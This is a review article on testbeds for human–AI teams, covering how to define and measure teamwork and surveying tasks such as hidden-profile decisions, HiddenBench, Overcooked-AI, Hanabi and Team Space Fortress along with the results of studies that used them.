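# Testbeds for human–AI teams: designing realistic, open-ended tasks and measuring how well the team performs

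## What a human–AI team testbed is and what it has to measure

A human–AI team testbed is a controlled, reusable task environment in which people and AI systems work towards a shared goal while software records what they do and scores the result. Researchers use testbeds to find out whether an AI system makes a good partner and how a team copes when its plans fail. Tasks range from labelling photographs to flying a simulated drone.

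### Teams, tasks and measures

*Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) takes its idea of a team from decades of research on military crews. A team is two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence, which means that members need each other's actions or information to do the task well. This definition excludes a soldier with a map, and a set of people who each report separately to the same officer. A human–AI team is therefore at least one person and one AI system that share a goal and depend on each other's work. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2025) adds that the machine must act with some independence and sometimes take the initiative.

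The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that "teammate" raises expectations designers can't meet, and that "supertool" would make it clearer that the person stays in control. The committee saw merit in this but kept the team metaphor, because the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. It added that a teammate need not have equal authority. For measurement, the label matters less than the members' interdependence, because researchers can't work out an interdependent team's performance by adding up what each member does alone. They therefore distinguish taskwork, the skills the job demands, from teamwork, the knowledge and habits that let members coordinate.

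An open-ended task has no single correct answer and no fixed path, so the team must partly decide its own goal and how to reach it. Planning a holiday, for example, includes discovering preferences that the traveller's opening request left out. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is a testbed that uses this task and two others. In it, a person and an AI agent built on a language model share an editor and a chat panel.

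Their testbed also shows the difference between two kinds of measure. An outcome measure captures what the team produced. Shao and colleagues use two: the share of sessions in which the team delivers anything within a limit on steps, and the quality of what it delivers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A process measure captures how the team worked. One of theirs is "initiative entropy". A language model marks each message that directs the work or establishes a common understanding, and pᵢ stands for member i's share of those messages. For a team of N members,

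H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log N

The value is 1 when all members take the initiative equally often, and the researchers set it to 0 when at least one member never does. If one partner in a pair sends 90% of the messages that take the initiative, the value is about 0.47. An even split could mean a healthy partnership or two members working toward different goals, so a high value isn't good in itself.

### Neither a solo benchmark nor a field trial

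A benchmark of an AI system alone gives the system an input and scores its output. It costs little to run and anyone can repeat it, but it doesn't measure any of the interaction between a person and the AI.

At the other extreme, a field trial puts the system into a real workplace. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that joined the chats and documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months and produced over 11,000 responses. Interviews with 17 users showed that the agent broke unwritten rules of teamwork and that users thought it should earn its autonomy step by step. Strangers who meet for an hour in a laboratory have few such rules. But the trial can't be rerun under the same conditions with a different agent or without one, and the researchers did not set out to score the teams' performance.

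A testbed gives up some of that realism so that the experimenter can hold the task fixed and change one thing about the team. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, took this control much further by having a language model play the human members too. Across 1,482 sessions on archaeological data, an AI agent working alone averaged 0.71. With one simulated collaborator it averaged 0.69 or 0.68, depending on the collaborator's profile, and with two it averaged 0.63. The three-member teams gained 0.13 when they first wrote down who knew what and then required approval for selected actions. Because the same model played every member and only the private instructions differed, the experiment isolates the losses due to coordination fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what a human archaeologist would add.

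### From drone crews to shared workspaces

The oldest testbeds in this line were built by psychologists for all-human crews. 

In *Acquiring Team-Level Command and Control Skill for UAV Operation*, Cooke, Pedersen and colleagues (2006) describe such a "synthetic task environment" as a middle ground between artificial laboratory tasks and uncontrollable field conditions. In their laboratory's drone task, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer fly a simulated aircraft and take reconnaissance pictures. Later experimenters replaced one of the three people with an AI system. In one such study, cited by the National Academies committee, the AI volunteered less information than human teammates did, and over time the people on its team also began to volunteer less.

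Researchers next used cooperative games, including the kitchen game *Overcooked* and the card game *Hanabi*. Games already have rules and a score, so researchers have much less to design. Rescue missions in *Minecraft* then gave teams a larger world to search and let several people take part at once.

Language models enabled the AI member of a team to hold a conversation, edit a document and run code. In Collaborative Gym, either partner may act or write at any moment, and the software notifies the other of changes. With 2024 models, real users preferred the best collaborative agents' work to that of fully autonomous agents in 86% of travel-planning comparisons. In tests with simulated users, teams with GPT-4o delivered a travel plan in about 75% of cases, compared with 87% for GPT-4o alone, but the teams' plans had a higher average quality score (0.64 compared with 0.59). Some of that difference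 could arise because the score covers only delivered plans, and the teams may have failed to deliver plans for harder trips. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), which used the Pairit platform, adds a human comparison group by randomly assigning recruits to human–human or human–AI teams.

### How varied the studied teams are

These environments differ so much that a result from one may not carry over to another. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 54 experimental studies by how team members depend on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads and how information flows. Five types of team accounted for most of the studies.

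| Type | Members | How they work | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | The AI recommends, then the person decides | Classifying images | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All interact, in different roles | Drone reconnaissance | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth, in different roles, under one leader | *Overcooked* | 6 |
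| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth, in the same role | Scoring goals in *Rocket League* | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | All interact, in the same role | Agreeing on quiz answers | 3 |

This literature counts both *Rocket League* players with AI teammates and a radiologist who accepts or rejects a machine's suggestion as human–AI teams, but a finding about shared leadership in the game is of little use to the radiologist. Hughes and Habli question whether a person with an AI assistant is a team at all, since the person could do the whole task alone and always makes the final decision. If a team requires an AI member that is more than a tool and has capabilities of its own, 25 of the 54 studies do not qualify.

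Most of the studies also used small teams. Thirty-four paired one person with one AI system, and none combined several people with several AI systems. Hughes and Habli searched only for the phrase "human-AI team" in papers from before April 2025, so they caught little of the recent work with language-model agents. But a wider search by University of Michigan researchers found a similar pattern. They examined 103 testbeds from 235 studies, according to Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025). Fifty-eight of the testbeds had one human and one agent, and eight had many of both. Only two allowed either the human or the agent to lead.

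### Why the National Academies asked for new testbeds

The National Academies committee, writing with the US Air Force in mind, was concerned about three sources of uncertainty. People vary, both inside the team and around it, and so does the environment, which soldiers call the fog of war. Older aids such as radar were meant to reduce uncertainty, but AI adds a third source because it has blind spots, conditions under which it fails in ways that neither its designers nor its users expect. The committee's example is a Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light. Blind spots become dangerous when they combine with the other two sources, as when an inattentive driver meets a situation that the car misreads.

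A simulation contains only the uncertainty its designers thought to put in. The committee accepted simulation for basic research, but held that a testbed without elements of real-world uncertainty would miss something critical. It cited a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The obstacles came from the system's surroundings, which the developers' accuracy tests had not covered.

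Its Research Objective 10-7 therefore calls for flexible testbeds that several disciplines can use, with enough real-world data to study blind spots and drift, which is the gradual mismatch between what a system learned and the conditions it now faces. The committee also wanted testbeds to be modular, so that a researcher could swap in a new algorithm or dataset without rebuilding the rest, and to remain in use after deployment, with people taking part whenever the software or the environment changed meaningfully.

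Verhagen and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had used most of the known testbeds only once or twice. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), the firm Sonalysts describes asking military experts and researchers what they valued in a testbed. Several told the firm to look at existing testbeds before building another. *Vertical Farm* (Li, Hammad and colleagues, 2025) offers a farming simulator as a common platform, which will only help if other groups adopt it.

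### The case for testing teams

The committee wanted better tests for systems that people would use together with AI. More recently, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argued in *Position* that benchmarks steer AI development as a whole, and that a field which only compares AI working alone with humans working alone will tend to build replacements for people. Such a field, they say, will also neglect skills that matter mostly when working with others, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. They argue for the link between benchmarks and the labour market but don't measure it. Their narrower point has firmer support, because they cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that the most accurate AI system can make for a worse team when people struggle to predict its failures. They also observe that tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing a bioweapon,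 already measure what a person can do with the system.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, made a similar case a year earlier for "centaur evaluations", in which a human and an AI system solve a task together. They add that such tests can be harder and more realistic than existing ones. That matters more as models saturate exam-style benchmarks. The forum post *Cyborg evals* proposes looking for tasks that a person and an AI system can solve together but that are hard for AI alone. Such tasks may become rarer as AI improves, and a team test can detect this only if it also tests the AI system by itself.

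An obvious objection is that recruiting people, getting ethical approval and running sessions takes far longer than running a model on a fixed set of questions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laboratories can share platforms, hire participants through crowdsourcing, and use simulated people for early screening, keeping real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They concede that simulated people show too little fatigue, bias and variety to replace real ones. They also want to keep testing AI systems on their own, because some systems, such as self-driving cars, need it.

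Kulveit and colleagues argue that testbeds for human–AI teams can't simply borrow their methods from human–computer interaction (HCI), as critics who call this work "just HCI" suggest. HCI has studied people and software for decades, but its validated instruments for things like trust and mental load depend on questionnaires, trained observers or participants who think aloud. These aren't practical for a leaderboard that takes hundreds of remote, often anonymous submissions. Researchers would need signals taken from the logs, and evidence that those signals measure what they are supposed to. This is a fair reply, but it means that until someone validates such signals, a large leaderboard for teams can show outcomes but not much about teamwork.

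Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first study that uses real problems from open-source software projects and compares four conditions: a human alone, an AI system alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The solo conditions are easy to cut when money is short, but without them the team scores are very hard to interpret.

### Two teams that both score 80

Suppose that Team A and Team B attempt the same task and each scores 80 out of 100. Team A's AI system would have scored 80 on its own, so the team did no better than one of its members. In Team B, neither the person nor the AI system could have passed 50 alone, so the team beat its better member by at least 30 points. The outcome measure alone does not show this difference.

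*AI should not be an imitation game*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page for centaur evaluations, uses f(K, L) for the performance that a computing budget K and L minutes of human time yield with a given model. The team's score is f(K, L), the AI system's score alone is f(K, 0), and the person's score alone is f(0, L). Teams A and B both have f(K, L) = 80. Team A's f(K, 0) is also 80, while Team B's f(K, 0) and f(0, L) are both 50 or less.

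Even with solo scores for comparison, we can't tell how a team reached its result. The person in Team A may have done nothing, or may have corrected some of the AI system's answers and spoiled others of equal worth. These cases call for different remedies, and only a record of who did what can distinguish them. Team B's members may have combined information that neither had in full, or may have simply split a job that was too long for one member to finish in the time allowed. We also can't use the scores to predict how a team would perform if one partner were replaced. If Team A's person worked with a weaker AI system, the new team might score only as well as that system or well above it, depending on what the person contributes, which the original score of 80 doesn't show.

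## Tasks that need a team: interdependence and incomplete information

Researchers can learn about teamwork from a score only if the team had to work together to earn it. Testbed designers therefore look for tasks in which members depend on each other's actions or know things the others don't. A task can have more or less of either property, and a designer can accidentally remove one when a team member is a computer program.

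### Levels of interdependence

Organisation researchers of the 1960s and 1970s distinguished four ways work can flow through a group. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, Sonalysts adopted the researchers' scale to compare testbeds.

| Level | How the work flows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Members work separately, and the team's output is the sum of theirs | Call-centre staff who each answer their own calls |
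| Sequential | Each member passes work on to the next, in one direction | An assembly line |
| Reciprocal | Neighbouring members pass work back and forth | A writer and an editor exchanging drafts |
| Intensive | Any member may exchange work or information with any other | A ship's crew working out why the engine has failed |

The same job can involve different levels of interdependence, depending on how the team does it. If a person and an AI system each label half of a stack of photographs, their interdependence is pooled. If the AI system labels them all and the person then checks the doubtful ones, the interdependence is sequential. If the person's corrections also change how the AI system labels the next batch, the interdependence is reciprocal.

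A task designed to need a team may not actually need one, so it helps to ask the people who do it. Arthur and colleagues (2005), working with military tasks, devised two rating scales for this, which Sonalysts reproduces. On the workflow scale, team members pick which of five diagrams is closest to how their work flows. One diagram shows a person working alone outside any team, and the other four show the levels in the table. On the team-relatedness scale, they rate each activity from 1 to 5 by how much they must work with teammates to do it as well as possible. For a tank crew, the activities include aiming and timing the tank's movement with the gunner's shots.

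Raters agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96 (1 would be perfect agreement), and they gave higher ratings on both scales to the tasks that the researchers had designed to be more interdependent. The two scales correlated only moderately, which is a reason to use both. Workers on an assembly line, for example, might pick the sequential diagram, which is near the middle of the workflow scale, and still say that they depend completely on their colleagues. However, the workflow scale records how members believe their work flows, which may differ from how it actually flows and from how it would flow best.

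### How designers make members need each other

A task can be made to need a team by giving members different powers or different information. In the *Minecraft* rescue missions, players have specialist roles such as medic. *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (Chang, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) divides both powers and information in a restaurant game with a waiter and a chef. The waiter sees what customers like and how much they might tip, and recommends a dish for each of them. Only the chef can cook, and only the chef sees how many potatoes are left. Potatoes are the most effective ingredient, and the supply is limited. If the two ignore each other, the waiter will recommend dishes that the chef can't make, and the chef will be guessing what customers want.

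Designers can also divide the necessary actions between two players. In the Forced Coordination kitchen of the game *Overcooked-AI*, a counter separates the two cooks. One can reach only the onions and plates, and the other only the pots and the serving hatch, so neither can serve a soup alone.

A time limit is a weaker way to create interdependence. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulated escape room in which a person directs several robots to find keys and open locks. A player who used only one robot would run out of time. The extra robots are therefore necessary, but robots that search separate rooms in parallel may have only pooled interdependence. In a second version with more interdependence, some of the keys for the final doors are behind other doors, and each robot sees only two squares around itself.

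*Blocks World for Teams*, by contrast, lets players finish without coordinating. *RT4T* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) describes a task in which two or more players search nine rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. Each player sees only the room they are in and can't see the other players, so they can coordinate only through a chat window. If they don't, they may fetch the same colour or get in each other's way, but they still deliver the blocks. Experimenters can vary the need for coordination by changing the colour sequence.

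An experiment at Delft University of Technology shows the consequences. Each of 24 students played with an agent at four levels of autonomy. At the highest level, where the agent made all its own decisions, students gave fewer commands but found the agent harder to follow. They also more often carried the same colour as the agent and more often found it blocking a doorway. Only 17% thought this version made the best team, while 63% chose the version one step below. Yet the four versions did not differ significantly in time to finish (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues suggest that the time lost to errors was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The players noticed the poor teamwork and the logs recorded it, but mistakes in this task carried too small a penalty to change the main outcome measure much.

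### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have a standard way to make a group decision depend on sharing information, called the hidden profile. The facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members.

Suppose two people and an AI system must choose between options A and B, and every merit counts equally. All three know the same four merits of A, and each also knows two merits of B that the others don't.

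| Member | Merits of A known | Merits of B known | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A1, A2, A3, A4 | B1, B2 | A, by 4 to 2 |
| Second person | A1, A2, A3, A4 | B3, B4 | A, by 4 to 2 |
| AI system | A1, A2, A3, A4 | B5, B6 | A, by 4 to 2 |
| All three together | A1, A2, A3, A4 | B1 to B6 | B, by 6 to 4 |

If they vote immediately, they unanimously choose A and are wrong. More generally, suppose all *n* members know the same *a* merits of A, and each also knows *u* merits of B that no one else knows. Each member compares *a* with *u*, but the team as a whole could compare *a* with *nu*. The task is a hidden profile when *u* < *a* < *nu*. In this example, 2 < 4 < 6.

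Sharing a few of the hidden merits isn't enough. If the first person mentions B1 and B2, the other two count four merits each for A and B, and the first person still prefers A. All three prefer B only after the group has disclosed at least five of the six hidden merits.

Ordinary conversation makes this unlikely. If each member mentions a random half of what they know, each merit of A has an 87.5% chance of coming up (1 − 0.5³) because all three members know it, while each merit of B has only a 50% chance because only one member does. On average, the discussion will cover 3.5 merits of A and 3 of B, and members who already agree have little reason to continue. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that real groups also spent much more of their discussion on common information than on unique information, and reached the right answer less often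 than groups whose members all had the full facts.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses this design for HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for groups of language models. In one task, four agents must choose among three places of safety. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire blocks the truck. The agents must combine the first two facts to rule out the bridge and the last two to rule out the tunnel. The answer is North Hill, which they can still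 reach by the driveway.

The researchers wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidates, of which they kept 57. They kept a candidate only if, before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents with all the facts were correct at least 80% of the time and agents with only their own facts were correct at most 20% of the time. In the latest version, from 2026, groups built from 15 different models averaged 30.1% correct after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

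These two conditions and the score before discussion also give a measure of how much the discussion achieved, which is the gain from discussion divided by the gain that complete information would have brought. The results below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
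| GPT-4.1, same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |

On the shared tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were better than people at using complete information but worse at getting it from each other. A further experiment on 18 tasks confirms that the agents' difficulty was in getting the information. GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7% in ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the software made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. They also reached 80% under a procedure that did not require full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. Telling agents to share everything helped less, with a score of 46.7% on the three original tasks.

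Larger groups gained less from talking. The improvement fell from 35 percentage points with three agents to less than one with seven, although the researchers had only five tasks for each of the larger sizes. No group mixed people with AI systems, and newer models may share information more readily than those in the study. The finding that the rules of conversation affect performance is probably more durable. Changing those rules raised the same model's score from 4% to 80% on the same tasks, so testbed designers need to keep the rules constant and report them with the scores.

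### Overcooked-AI

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, which is based on a commercial video game and became one of the most popular testbeds for research on human–AI teams. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it for 20 points, as many times as they can before time runs out. Both players see the whole kitchen, so only their partner's intentions are hidden from them.

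In the Cramped Room, one of five kitchens, the cooks mainly have to avoid bumping into each other. In the Counter Circuit, either cook can carry onions round to the pot, but passing them across the middle counter is faster.

Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves did very well with those copies and much worse with people. In one kitchen, such an agent used only the top pot and waited beside it while the human filled the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent by pairing it with a simple model that imitated human play. In a study with 60 online participants, this agent scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

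Agents in Overcooked-AI may score poorly with unfamiliar partners because those partners bring about situations the agents have never practised. Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely, and the usual view was that agents trained without humans develop private conventions that people can't follow. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested the simpler explanation by starting practice games from a much wider range of situations, still without letting agents from different training runs train together. In the Counter Circuit, agents had averaged 163 points with the partner they trained with and 59 with agents from other runs. After the change, the average with unfamiliar partners rose to 140. In Forced Coordination, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners shrank from 61 points to 8. All the pairs were made up of agents, so people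 may still pose further difficulty, but a poor score with an unfamiliar partner in Overcooked-AI is weak evidence of a failure to coordinate.

A high score is also not proof that the players worked together. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) had 36 students play with four kinds of agent. They counted how often one player's action set up an action by the other that contributed to a finished soup, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up and cooks it. This count correlated strongly with the score in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81), but only weakly in the Counter Circuit (r = 0.19), where each cook can manage alone. In the Counter Circuit, the agents did not act on 70% to 98% of the opportunities that people set up for them, depending on the agent.

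The correlation is high in Forced Coordination partly because teams can't score without handovers. Each soup needs three onions and a plate to cross the counter, so five soups, worth 100 points, need 20 handovers. The best teams, with 100 points, recorded that number. A team can't reach a given score in such a kitchen without a minimum of cooperation, but it could still cooperate slowly or clumsily.

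In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues limited how far each cook can see and added several recipes, with a sign that shows the recipe only to nearby cooks. Agents with a limited view can still memorise a kitchen that never changes, so the game picks the recipe at random. In the new kitchens, only one cook can see the sign. In some, that cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook but deducts points. In others, the partner must work out the recipe from the ingredients the first cook puts in the pot.

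These kitchens are much harder for agents that haven't trained together. In one kitchen with a button, agents trained by self-play averaged 154 points with their own partner and −55 with others. Scores can be negative because the game deducts points for wrong dishes. Practising from more varied situations raised the average with other partners only to −17. It helped more in a kitchen where cooks learn the recipe by watching, raising that average from 36 to 112, so unfamiliar situations still account for some of the difficulty there.

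### Hanabi

In the card game *Hanabi*, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. The team tries to build five piles, one for each colour, each in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it places, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which must point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hints and gets one back for each discard or completed pile. The game ends if the team plays three cards wrongly.

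Because hints are scarce, players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to indicate that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test of cooperation and showed that such codes work poorly with unfamiliar partners. Learning agents from independent training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

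In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 people to play three games of Hanabi with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer. Other-Play is a learning agent whose training was meant to prevent private codes and prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), but participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and understood it better. Experienced players judged Other-Play especially harshly. One participant scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another gave up on Other-Play after it ignored several hints.

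This is a small study, mostly of experienced players, and the luck of the deck adds a lot of noise, so it can't show that the two agents were equally good. The preference is much clearer, and it matters for any team that has to keep working together. In a follow-up with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found that other measures of an agent predicted people's preferences better than the team's score did. Researchers now also use the game to develop questionnaires about cooperation. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 participants each played two games with a person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learning agent.

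Human participants are expensive, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with stand-ins trained on more than 147,000 games from an online Hanabi site. Other researchers can't download the stand-ins to practise with, but once they register an experiment they can play 1,000 games against them through a server. They also get 3,079 of the human games to learn from. Using stand-ins makes the test cheap and repeatable, but they resemble enthusiasts more than they do the general public, because players on the site follow an elaborate shared set of conventions and average over 23 points in the published games.

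In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models by having copies of the same model play together. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The models date from 2025 and earlier, so the gap may have changed. Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after a third mistake, while Dizdarević and colleagues give it zero, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

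### Information parity

All of these designs rely on information parity: every member, human or AI, receives only the information that its role is supposed to have. Software can easily break this condition because the program that runs the task holds every member's information. If the AI system in the three-member example above received all three briefings, it would immediately count 6 to 4 and give the right answer. The team would get full marks even though nobody had asked a question or shared a fact. The HiddenBench experiment with forced disclosure shows how large this effect can be.

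Information can leak in less obvious ways than through a shared briefing. If two people in a team exchange private messages and the AI system reads both sides, it learns things that a human in its place would have to ask for. Even when all the messages are public, an AI system that reads them all at once gets information that a person could miss because they can't follow several conversations at a time. Training can leak information too. In the restaurant game, Chang and colleagues had fourteen people practise by playing both waiter and chef, and noted that this gave them complete information. One of the AI chefs then learned from those games, whose players knew more than a chef is supposed to know.

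Researchers who add a new channel between team members have to check that it doesn't reveal information a member is supposed to lack. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives agents a signal about what their partner is paying attention to, and tests this method in an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe. The signal covers only the area the receiving agent can already see, because a wider signal might give the recipe away.

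Help with reasoning is a harder case. In one of Ramesh and colleagues' set-ups, the game software gave each model a list of the colours and numbers that every card could still be, along with advice on strategy. Two of the strongest models gained 2.7 points on average, while most models without step-by-step reasoning did worse. A careful player could work out everything in the list from the hints, but working it out and remembering it is a large part of what makes Hanabi difficult, so a human teammate without the list is playing a harder game. Ramesh and colleagues also tried a version in which the models had to make their own deductions and carry their notes from turn to turn, which is closer to what people do.

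Designers can check for information leaks by running the AI system alone with only the information its role allows. If the system matches the team's score, either information has leaked or the task never needed the other members. A second run with all the information gives a ceiling, as in HiddenBench.

Strict parity has a drawback, because real AI systems often see more than their human colleagues. The ability to search a company's entire archive in seconds makes an assistant useful, and a test that took the archive away would understate its usefulness. A test of whether a particular product helps a particular team should therefore probably give the AI system the access it would have at work. But the system has to start without the answers if the aim is to find out whether it can draw information out of people and pass on what they need.

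## Opponents and competitors

An opponent is a person or program that gains when the team loses, and it can choose its moves in response to the team's. An *Overcooked-AI* kitchen or a shuffled *Hanabi* deck can make a task hard, but neither adapts to what the team does. An opponent can exploit predictable coordination. For example, if the member who scouts ahead always goes left, the opponent can wait on the left. It can also deliberately hide the information the team most needs, whereas a shuffled deck hides cards regardless of their importance. The value of a plan also depends on how the opponent responds to it.

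Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, used a game small enough to work this out exactly. In each round a defender decides whether to watch a network, and an attacker decides whether to hack it. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. These are the defender's average points:

| | Attacker hacks | Attacker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Defender watches | +3 | −2 |
| Defender does nothing | −10 | 0 |

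If the attacker hacks in a random half of the rounds, the defender should always watch, which earns an average of 0.5 points a round. But an attacker who notices this can stop hacking, and the defender then loses 2 points every round. If the attacker instead hacks at random in 2 rounds out of 15, the defender loses an average of 4/3 points a round whether they watch or not.

### Team Space Fortress

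*Team Space Fortress* adds a simple opponent to a task that needs two players. The players fly spaceships around a rotating, shielded fortress. The fortress shoots at the first ship to enter the zone around it, and the back of its shield opens while it fires. One player, the bait, enters first to draw its fire. The other, the shooter, gets behind the fortress and fires through the gap. A ship is lost if it hits a missile, the fortress or the edge of the map. The team's score is the number of fortresses it destroys in a one-minute game.

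The fortress penalizes bad timing, but it follows fixed rules, and the same trick works against it every time. The game therefore tests coordination under fire more than the ability to outwit an opponent.

In *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, Li, Ni and colleagues began by studying teams of people. They formed squads of two baits and two shooters and swapped partners halfway through, which helped them separate each player's skill from how well particular partners worked together. Both affected the score. Players who outside raters judged had changed their style of play after the swap tended to be in better teams.

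The researchers then built 13 bait agents and 11 shooter agents and tested them in pairs. The best shooter depended on the bait. A "mirror" shooter, which keeps to the opposite side of the fortress from the bait, averaged 8.1 kills a minute with one bait and 3.2 with another. A shooter trained by trial and error averaged 6.6 and 5.1 with the same two baits.

An earlier paper on the project, *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2021), reported that pairs of agents averaged 6.03 kills and pairs of people 2.60, and called most of the agent pairs superhuman. The comparison is unfair because, as Li and colleagues explain, the people had flown ships without friction, which are very hard to control, and the researchers added friction only later. The agents also received exact positions and speeds from the game, while people had to read them off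 a screen.

For the first human–agent experiment, the researchers recruited 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person took one role and played three games with each of five agents, which gave 54 valid sessions. To measure how closely a person played like a given agent A, the researchers calculated

similarity = (1/T) Σ log π_A(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at moment t, aₜ is what the person did, and π_A(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that agent A would have done the same. The sum runs over T moments, and values closer to zero mean greater similarity.

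Human–agent teams scored higher when the person played more like the agent that had worked best with their partner in the agent-only games (r = 0.83 for human shooters and 0.64 for human baits). Li and colleagues conclude that pairings that work between agents also work with people. Skill may explain some of the correlation, though. Three of the five bait agents had a mirror shooter as their best match, so a person who played like one would have done well with most of their partners.

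The second experiment recruited 134 people for 15 games each and kept 71 valid sessions. It compared three kinds of partner:

- **Adaptive:** before each game, the agent found which library agent the person had most resembled in the previous game, and switched to that agent's best match.
- **Fixed:** the agent kept one randomly chosen way of playing throughout, so only the person could adapt.
- **Random:** the agent changed its way of playing at random before each game, so the person had little to adapt to.

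The researchers treated the first five games as practice. Over the last ten, human shooters with an adaptive bait did 42.3% better than those with a random one (p = 0.008), but not reliably better than those with a fixed one (p = 0.122). The adaptive group led both others in games 6 to 8, but then people with a fixed partner caught up, so the adaptive agent would have looked much better if the experiment had ended after game 8. Mutual adaptation, in which both partners adjust, therefore seems to have helped teams reach a good level sooner, but not a higher level.

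For people playing as baits, the type of partner made no significant difference (p = 0.52). The software classified most of the human baits as the same type of player, so the adaptive shooter chose the same way of playing 90% of the time and had little chance to adapt.

### Mixed teams in competitive games

In capture the flag, each team tries to take the other's flag back to its own base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play it in the video game *Quake III Arena*, with both people and other agents as teammates (*Capture the Flag*, 2019). The preprint, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018), describes a tournament in which the agents had a higher win rate than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. According to DeepMind, which built the agents, strong humans won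 only 21% of the time even when the researchers slowed the agents' reactions.

The training method is still relevant to testbed design, although superhuman play in a video game is no longer new. The agents learned in a population of 30, so they couldn't rely on the habits of one partner or opponent. Early in training they often followed their teammates around, but they did this less as they learned to divide the work. A win rate would not have revealed that change. A high win rate as a teammate also doesn't prove good teamwork, because an agent with excellent aim helps any team it joins.

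Cybersecurity competitions also use the name "capture the flag", but for a different contest in which a "flag" is usually a hidden piece of text that proves an entrant has solved a puzzle. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants who had an AI assistant at a live event, while autonomous agents attempted the same new puzzles. These entrants are competitors rather than opponents because they compete for rank but don't change each other's puzzles. Unlike rank, the number of puzzles an entrant solves doesn't depend on who else entered.

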